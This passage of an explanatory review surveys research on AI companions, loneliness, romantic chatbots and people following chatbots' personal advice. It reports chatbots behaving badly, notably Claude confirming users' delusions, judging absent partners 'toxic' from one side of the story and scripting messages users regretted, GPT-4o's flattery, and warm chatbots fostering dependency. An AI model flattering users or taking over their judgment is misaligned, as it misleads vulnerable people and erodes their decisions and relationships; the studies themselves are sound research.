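These surveys can't establish a trend because none of them repeated a question about AI friends or partners with a comparable sample at a later date. The Institute for Family Studies' earlier 1% and YouGov's 18% aren't directly comparable, even though YouGov carried out both surveys. The questions differed, and the first figure covers people under 40, while the second covers only those under 30.

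Two Wheatley Institute surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure in the later one doesn't show that use fell. *Virtual Valentines?* (2025) found that nearly one in five adults had ever chatted with an AI romantic partner. The 15% that the institute reported a year later was for regular use among young couples.

Trends in general chatbot use are not a reliable substitute for data on AI friends or partners. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports a rise in use since 2024, but Pew changed its question, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Two Gallup surveys of young Americans gave different results. In the one for the Walton Family Foundation and Harvard Business Review, the share who had used a chatbot in the past month rose from 58% to 74% within a year. In the other, which drew 14- to 29-year-olds from a random panel, use of generative AI had hardly changed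 since March 2025, with about half using it at least weekly.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* comes closest to showing a trend: participants' logs show that they gradually used AI more as a companion. Andrew Dugan, Gallup's lead researcher on the 16-country study, told reporters he would not be surprised if AI companionship became more common over the next five years, according to Infobae. Gallup could test this by repeating the survey with the same wording and sampling methods.

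## What AI companionship does to loneliness and human relationships

A Gallup study found that young people who use AI for company are lonelier than others, but it couldn't show whether AI was the cause. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out by running experiments lasting from fifteen minutes to four weeks and by following users for about a year.

### Replacement, supplement or practice

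A woman who has just moved to a new city might talk to a chatbot for an hour every evening. If AI company replaces human company, that hour comes out of time she would have spent with people, and she doesn't join a choir or ring her sister because she feels less need to. If it supplements human company, the hour comes out of watching television, and she sees people as often as before. She might also use the chatbot to rehearse an awkward conversation or get used to talking about herself, and then find both easier with her new neighbours.

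These hypotheses lead to different predictions:

| Hypothesis | When someone starts using an AI companion | When they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | They see less of other people | They see more of other people |
| Supplement | They feel less lonely and see people as often as before | The loneliness returns, and they see people as often as before |
| Practice | They gradually see more of other people | They keep what they gained |

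AI companionship could ease loneliness for some people and reduce others' contact with people, or do both to the same person at different times. For example, a chatbot might help a widower cope with his first winter alone, but make him less likely to go out and see people in the spring.

### Relief within fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single conversation with an AI companion makes people feel less lonely. The researchers randomly assigned online workers to spend fifteen minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI but were told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

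| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI companion they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness by about 7 points, as much as the other person did, even though it ran on a long-outdated version of GPT-3. People also felt less lonely afterwards than they had expected to. In another of the team's experiments, an AI companion reduced loneliness over a week. The researchers attribute the relief mainly to people feeling heard.

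The groups in the table are small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, who had failed a comprehension check. Most failed because of a confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included them. A bigger problem is that the study compared the chatbot with a stranger typing on a crowdsourcing site and with doing nothing, which meant sitting for fifteen minutes without a phone or even a pet.

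When contact continues, a human may reduce loneliness more than an AI companion does. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. The human pairs had the advantage of having met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

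A fall in loneliness after a chat is compatible with all three hypotheses. If the woman in the new city feels less lonely after an evening chat, she may sleep better and go to the choir the next day, or she may feel she doesn't need the choir.

### The four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI

A longer trial can show whether the relief lasts and whether people start to see less of each other. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as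 using it too much.

In the revised version of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version reported several significant effects, including better results with the expressive voice than with text.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned how people chatted but not for how long. They controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who fell out with a flatmate in the second week might still have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

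Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial can compare voice with text but can't show whether four weeks with a chatbot are better or worse than four weeks without one. On average, people were a little less lonely at the end than at the start, but that might have happened without the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who saw the chatbot as a friend spent less time with others and were more emotionally dependent on it by the end of the study. The chatbot may have replaced human company, but the same pattern would also appear if shy people were quicker to befriend a chatbot.

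### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Developers can make a chatbot more or less friendly, so it matters whether friendliness itself affects people. Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues varied friendliness directly in the trial for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, confiding in the user or claiming to have feelings. They added this pattern to the model as it ran, multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The chatbot was effusive at 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1.

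For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The researchers distinguish between liking, or how much people enjoy something, and wanting, or how strongly they are drawn to it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them.

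After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Yet people with the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Preference training usually relies on ratings of single exchanges, so it would reward developers for warmth that users soon enjoy less.

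The effects were strongest when the chatbot was moderately warm. People liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was closer to the moderately warm version than to any other.

At the end, participants could take a little extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. Some were probably just being polite, but those who said goodbye were much sadder about parting than those who didn't.

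The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That share is weak evidence on its own, since a quarter of people would fall into this group if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot, about one more fell into the group than if they had used a cold one.

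None of this measurably changed people's social lives. The researchers combined loneliness and social connectedness into one score, which was about the same with warm and cold chatbots. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from each other) in favour of the warm ones, and could easily have been due to chance. People felt slightly better right after a warm conversation, but this too faded over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

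Ten minutes of conversation a day can't replace much human company, so the result doesn't rule out that chatbots replace it for people who talk to them for hours. It is evidence against the idea that a warm chatbot relieves most people's loneliness for longer than an evening. But the participants were ordinary adults, and an average can hide benefits for the few who were very lonely.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

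In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day and randomly assigned them to go without AI for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to a point where 54% of the others were lonelier. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more support from others, but no improvement in mood or general wellbeing.

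Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Most used it mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. About 8% of the two-week group's written comments mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Asking for help is one way people keep in touch, so a chatbot may replace some human contact even if no one treats it as a friend.

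There are reasons to be careful with this result:

- Everyone knew which group they were in. Someone who has an $80 bonus for giving up AI may make a point of seeing friends, or may expect to feel better and answer accordingly.
- More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than of the two-week group (14%). The researchers adjusted for this, but an adjustment can only use what they measured.
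- All participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who were strongly attached to a chatbot would probably have refused.

Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely, although its recorded use of ChatGPT was not significantly lower than the other group's. Renewed friendships could explain that, or people's belief that the break had done them good. People who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more, although a simple version of replacement would predict that they would. People who had had their accounts for longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become more embedded in their routines.

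### A year with Character.AI

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Of the original group, 59% had a human partner.

People's habits tended to persist. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to confide in them and treat them as companions a year later, whatever their initial reason for using them. About a quarter of those who answered again had stopped using the chatbots.

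In the second survey, users who were more involved with the chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers see this as support for the idea that chatbots replace human contact, but they asked about time with others only in that survey. They therefore can't tell whether anyone's human contact had fallen, or whether it fell before or after their chatbot use grew. Involvement a year earlier did not predict later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for current use and earlier wellbeing.

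The links are also weak. A person whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would spend about 0.17 standard deviations less time than average with other people. A difference of that size in time with people is associated with a difference of only about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing.

Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Those who did answer it had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences as far as they could. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots.

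### Romantic chatbots and human partners

A romantic chatbot could also compete with a partner the user already has. All 2,431 respondents in the Wheatley Institute's survey, aged 18 to 30, were dating, engaged or married, and 15% regularly used a romantic chatbot. Among those regular users:

- Nearly 30% said their partner did not know about it, and another 25% said their partner knew only partly.
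- 69% said it was important to them that their partner never learned the full extent of it.
- 68% found it easier to talk about their feelings to the AI than to real people.
- 56% wished that conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI.

The institute's headline finding is that half of users hide the habit, but that figure includes the 14% whose partners were "mostly aware". About three in ten users keep it completely secret.

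Using a romantic chatbot was associated with poorer communication and with what the institute calls a 46% lower likelihood of being in a stable relationship. The institute doesn't specify in its press release whether "likelihood" means probability or odds. If 60% of non-users were in stable relationships, a 46% lower probability would mean 32% of users were in one, while 46% lower odds would mean 45% were.

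The survey can't show whether the chatbots caused the instability. Brian Willoughby, the lead author, says that people in poor relationships may be seeking out AI, or that using AI may weaken their commitment. A woman might start telling a chatbot about her day because her boyfriend never asks, in which case the relationship was in trouble before she turned to the chatbot. Something else could also cause both the chatbot use and the instability. A man who isn't sure he wants to be with his girlfriend may be more open to flirting with a chatbot and more likely to leave. Even if using a chatbot does cause harm, the harm could come from the secrecy rather than from anything the chatbot provides.

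The sample is also limited to people who were still together. It leaves out couples who had already split up over a chatbot, which could make the habit look less harmful than it is. It also leaves out people who learned from a chatbot that they should leave a bad relationship.

To find out which came first, researchers would need to follow couples from before either partner used a romantic chatbot.

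### What users say they get from it

Many users say that AI companions help them. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of the app-store reviews they collected for Replika, a companion app, mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of those for ChatGPT. Of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness, 89% were positive. One reviewer wrote that they had nobody to talk to after a break-up and found the conversations calming. People who felt worse may have deleted the app without writing a review, but thousands of people described a benefit.

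Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes two users in more detail. Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, is unemployed and has an autoimmune disorder. Her husband works a lot, and her friends and family live abroad. She first asked Claude to work out the calories in her dogs' food and did not set out to find a companion. She says her options are to talk to herself, the dogs or the chatbot. Rob, a software engineer, began his relationship with an AI girlfriend while he was caring for two sick relatives and his usual support was failing him. He says he would "absolutely" have gone if a good friend had offered to take him to lunch and talk.

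Both describe using AI to supplement human company, turning to it when no one was available. Their accounts deserve weight on this point because they know who was there to talk to. They are less reliable about the long-term effects, since neither can know how life would have gone without the chatbot. Rob's AI relationship has lasted 18 months, and a friend might now find him harder to reach. Tait bases some of the improvement she reports, such as Vera's higher self-esteem, on the chatbots' answers to her questions, which are not evidence of how either person is doing.

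*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which asked members of Reddit communities about their AI companions, has the same limit. It concludes that such accounts can show what companionship means to users but not whether it improves their wellbeing or displaces other relationships. The paper distinguishes companions that serve as a bridge to other people from those that become a substitute for unavailable care. Such a substitute is not necessarily bad, since a housebound person may have no one to reconnect with.

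There is less evidence that practising with an AI companion helps people socially. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users interviewed by Yuan and colleagues said AI companions let them rehearse social situations. But when Yuan's team compared Reddit users' posts from before and after they took up AI companions, several kinds of distress were more common afterwards. None of the trials above tested whether people handled a real conversation better after practising with a chatbot. Practice with a partner that always has time and rarely objects may also teach the wrong lessons. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, talking over a quarrel with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to apologise.

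### When a company changes the companion

People's reactions to losing an AI companion show how strong the attachment can be. In early 2023, Replika removed erotic role play from its app, and users felt that their companions had become someone else. Some mourned them, and their mental health got worse, according to a study that Do and colleagues cite. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, Banks collected responses from 58 users. Many described the loss as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on a different service.

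The same thing happened with a general-purpose chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had embarrassed the company that spring. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some missed a useful tool, while others wrote of losing an irreplaceable friend.

Do and colleagues studied 30 such changes on 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026, using software to measure signs of distress in posts on the Reddit forums devoted to each service. Immediately after a change, posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. The rise tended to be larger when the change removed what had sustained the relationship. For some kinds of distress, it tended to be smaller when the company gave users more help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations.

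The method partly guarantees this result. Unless a companion disappeared, the team included a change only if users' negative reactions to it were documented. The forums also attract the most upset users, so a rise in distressed posts could mean that individuals felt worse or that unhappy users posted more. The study gives no estimate of how many users suffered.

Still, these cases are better evidence of dependence than the trials are, because dependence includes distress when the AI system is unavailable, and in these cases the system was unavailable. They don't show that the companion had replaced anyone. Someone who grieves for a dog may have had a full life with both the dog and their friends.

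The cases do show that the company controls the relationship. A human partner can also change or leave, but a company's product decision can change or end thousands of relationships on the same day. Users can't keep an old version running on the company's servers, and they may not know why it changed. Some changes are meant to protect users. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and some young people found the loss very distressing. An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that people feel less loss when they know in advance that an interaction with an AI will end, especially if they are strongly attached.

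### Dating, marriage and friendship across a population

None of these studies shows that AI has changed how many people date, marry or have close friends. They measure individuals, and most last a month or less. National statistics wouldn't settle the question either, because people in many countries had been marrying later for decades before ChatGPT.

A real effect could also be too small to see in national averages. According to Pew, 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship. If each of them spent half an hour a day less with other people as a result, the national average would fall by just over a minute a day. If the 24% who use chatbots daily for any purpose each lost ten minutes because they no longer asked anyone for help, the average would fall by more than two minutes. These losses are hypothetical, but they show why ordinary use could affect a whole society more than companionship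 does.

Studies of users also leave out the people around them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, when someone turns from a friend to an AI companion, the friend loses company too. If the friend then turns to a chatbot, both have fewer people to call, and going back becomes harder for both. Researchers can't detect this by assigning chatbots to people who don't know each other. They would have to assign them to whole groups of friends, such as the students in a hall of residence, and measure how often the members of each group meet.

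Researchers could run a cheaper test by comparing users who were just under 18 when Character.AI's age limit took effect with users who were just over. If AI companions replace human company, the younger group should have started seeing their friends more, unless they lied about their age or moved to another app.

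## Asking AI what to do in personal decisions

People may ask a chatbot whether to change jobs or leave a partner even if they don't consider it a friend. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. People wanted personal advice in about 6% of these conversations, according to the University of Michigan. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

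AI advice on personal decisions can help people think or replace their thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs that the chatbot was replacing users' judgment.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Wealth and freedom are not part of this definition, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values counts as empowered.

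Their main example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could disempower this person in three ways:

| Form | In the forest example | What the team rated as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | He comes to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
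| Value judgment distortion | He knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the conversation pressures him into putting economic needs first | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
| Action distortion | He wants to protect the forest but has no time, so the AI writes his public comment, which does not express his view | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

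The direction of the influence doesn't matter. A chatbot that pressured a supporter of the development into putting the forest first would also be distorting his values.

The man in the last row could still write his own comment, so he has lost no skill. Losing a skill also doesn't always disempower people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

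The team also looked for four "amplifying factors", which don't disempower anyone by themselves but might make it more likely:

- Authority projection: the user treats the AI as a superior authority, such as a mentor or, in extreme cases, a "Master".
- Attachment: the user has a strong emotional bond with the AI, for example as a romantic partner.
- Reliance and dependency: the user needs the AI to function in daily life.
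- Vulnerability: the user is in distress, for example because of a mental health crisis or a bereavement.

A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the team mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to situational disempowerment, whether or not they do.

### How models rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three forms and four factors.

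When Opus rated a conversation's potential for disempowerment as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as regret or an action taken because of a false belief. The researchers call this actualised disempowerment. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers did not have to read anyone's private messages.

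To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus wrongly flags something rare. It rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in 200 of the conversations that passed the first filter, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. In a separate test, the filter also missed some cases, removing about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential.

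### How often it happened

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two forms was rarer, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The middle column of the table adds the summary's rates for moderate and severe cases.

| Form | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
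|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | about 0.05% | about 0.5% | none found |
| Action distortion | about 0.02% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

The rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

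The 8% includes conversations rated moderate, a rating that could apply if the user regularly asked "what should I do" about important decisions or wanted to be told whether they were a good person. Many people ask family members the same things, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude harmed one in twelve of the people who asked it about love. Signs of actual disempowerment appeared in only about 0.6% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, according to Anthropic's chart.

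Even these signs are hard to interpret. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. They may also be lower, because a man who thanks Claude for opening his eyes to a conspiracy may have already believed in it for years, and a woman who regrets a text may have meant every word and be sorry only because the other person said no.

Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential. Severe vulnerability, which occurs in about 1 in 300 conversations, would appear in roughly 300,000 a day.

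They consider 100 million a conservative figure, given how many people use ChatGPT. But the calculation assumes that Claude's rate holds for other chatbots. That rate could be higher for a chatbot that people use less for programming, or lower for one that agrees with its users less. Any false alarms in the original rate carry over to the estimate. The same person may also account for several of the 76,000.

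### What people asked for

Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, which preference training can encourage. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In severe cases, Claude responded to stories about surveillance or divine missions with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users built further claims on each reply.

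When users asked for moral judgments, Claude often judged people based only on the user's account. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Some partners are abusive, so some of that advice may have been right. Neither Claude nor the model that rated the conversation could check, because both had only the user's side.

Action distortion potential most often came from complete scripts. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Some users regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". These users still had to press send, whereas an AI agent can act without being asked a question.

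Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push these users in a particular direction. It says they were "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and Claude went along. The conversations partly support this, because users asked for verdicts and scripts and seldom objected to them. But "voluntarily" is a poor description of what someone does in a crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common among vulnerable users. Anthropic also decides how Claude responds when someone tries to hand over a decision, and could train it to ask what the user wants before drafting a break-up message.

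### Whether the problem grew during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment also increased that summer but fell again towards the end.

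The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out, which suggests the models weren't the whole explanation. People also talked more about high-risk topics such as relationships, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

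The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential may also have risen only because users made fewer other complaints. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are complaints about simple errors and 20 have disempowerment potential. If a better model makes fewer errors, so that those complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, users rate only 700 conversations. The share with disempowerment potential then rises from 2% to almost 3%, although there are still only 20 of them.

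The data don't show which of these explanations is right, so they are weak evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering. Newer models may do better on at least one cause of disempowerment, sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance in spring 2026, and in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then added training data on personal guidance, and says that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when advising on relationships. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover only sycophancy, not disempowerment as a whole.

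### Why people approve of these conversations

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief also gave their conversations above-average ratings, which suggests that they did not realise they had been misled.

Approval ratings were below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. This is partly by definition, because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. Ratings were also low for actualised value judgment distortion, but they deserve little weight because the researchers had found no clear example of it to test the classifier on.

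People may have rated these conversations highly because they like being told what to do, or because the conversations helped in other ways. Someone who spends an hour with Claude after a break-up might be grateful for the comfort and ignore its judgment of her ex. Her rating would cover the whole conversation, and nobody knows how she would have rated one in which Claude had asked what she wanted.

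Training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which scores answers during preference training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to get a chatbot to take over a decision, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A preference model then picked the best reply from batches of different sizes. Disempowering replies should have been picked more often from larger batches if the model favoured them, and less often if it penalised them. The share of disempowering replies it picked hardly changed with batch size.

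This suggests that the preference model didn't cause the problem and wouldn't fix it. But another model sorted the replies into disempowering and acceptable, and it was unreliable, sometimes sorting two replies with the same advice differently because one added "but you know best". Random errors like these could hide a real preference. The team had also chosen the conversations because they tended to produce bad replies, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

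### What one company's conversations can show

All of these figures come from Claude users, and other chatbots have different users and behave differently. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a woman who asked Claude about her marriage later followed the advice, or whether she also asked her mother.

Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, list Anthropic as their affiliation, and Anthropic's models both took part in the conversations and rated them. Anthropic has reason to play down such a problem, although it published findings that reflect badly on its product. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had already co-written the paper that set out the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which could have inclined them to see more disempowerment.

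The team has published its instructions to the rating model, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own conversations. Outsiders are also gaining some access to Claude's conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Whether people follow the advice

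In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed a hobby.

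Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who also had advice to follow because GPT-4o gives suggestions even in conversations about gardening.

The 75.6% is less striking because the control group's figure was also high. Nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have said yes to please the researchers or counted advice they would have acted on anyway, such as going to bed earlier. The difference of 16 percentage points is better evidence that advice on a problem has some influence of its own, though the two groups also received different kinds of advice.

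Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that people seemed to follow important advice as readily as trivial advice. More than 60% said they had followed advice that a model rated as having high or very high stakes. Among those who considered their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

That is a high rate, but it doesn't show that people ignore the stakes, because participants followed advice on the most severe problems less often than advice on moderate ones. Higher stakes were also estimated to make people slightly less likely to follow advice, though the data are compatible with anything from a clear drop to almost none. Most participants brought fairly ordinary problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to divorce.

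The researchers also gave some versions of the chatbot personal details about the participant, including answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share of participants who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither this trial nor the persuasion experiments tested a chatbot that could draw on a year of conversations.

### Whether the advice helped

On average, discussing a problem did not make people any happier than chatting about a hobby. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about a hobby, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. In each group, symptoms of depression or anxiety became noticeably worse in about 6% to 8% of people.

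People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

A trial like this could miss much of what makes advice good. A man who sees a doctor about a mole on a chatbot's advice may be no happier three weeks later, even if the advice saved his life. The benefits of pension advice take decades to appear. The trial also had no group that asked a friend or thought the problem over alone, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

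The advice was mostly safe. A second model checked every message for harmful advice before it reached the participant, and the researchers later reviewed the messages it flagged. They judged that 0.09% of all messages might have been harmful. Without the check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

However, harmful advice is hard to recognise. To train the checking model, the team had professionals such as clinicians and family counsellors rate sample advice, and agreement among them was only slight to fair. Safe advice can also be wrong for the person. Suggesting an honest talk with one's brother breaks no professional rule, but it may be a mistake if he has just lost his job.

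### Five days of relationship advice

A later trial by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed people who asked for advice repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot. One had no information about the user, another had access to the previous days' conversations, and the third had a profile from a long questionnaire. The researchers analysed the 992 participants who talked to the chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days and passed an attention check.

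In all three groups, people became more willing to accept and act on the chatbot's advice as the days passed. They also felt closer to it and rated it more competent. Personal information didn't strengthen these feelings, and at first it made people less receptive to the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that a chatbot that seems to know a stranger too well comes across as intrusive.

By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. The researchers also report that people in two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not show this decline. One possible reason is that a chatbot reciting facts from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, which makes it harder to treat as a replacement for a friend.

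If the decline is real, it matters more than the growing trust in AI, because someone who stops asking friends also loses the people most likely to notice bad advice. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. Spending a week thinking about strained relationships might make anyone warier of confiding in people. The researchers also measured how comfortable people said they would be confiding in others, but did not check whether they later did so.

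Greater trust did not clearly make people gullible. In a final task, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered some impossible ideas. Those with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of these than the others did. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes and others in which people followed moral advice from AI less often when the AI justified it badly.

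### When it makes sense to defer

Relying on someone else's judgment is often wise. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor, who controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes how she understands her own illness. That gives the doctor considerable potential to disempower her. Patients are still usually right to rely on doctors, partly because medicine has safeguards. Doctors are trained in ethics and are supposed to act in the patient's interest and respect her choices.

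A chatbot has fewer of these safeguards. It can't examine a patient, it has no licence to lose, and it may tell people what they want to hear. But it is available at night and doesn't charge by the hour. For someone who can't get an appointment for six weeks, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a web search.

The kind of question also matters. A woman with a damaged knee can reasonably defer on how often an operation succeeds, because surgeons have records and she doesn't. But whether hiking again is worth six months of recovery depends on how much she cares about hiking, and no adviser knows that better than she does. A good doctor would ask her, and a chatbot could too, then help her compare the options without choosing one.

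Financial advice is similar because it can be judged against established standards. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice had faults, such as poor adjustments to spending after a change in income. Someone with no other plan might still be better off following it, and could check the weak points with an adviser.

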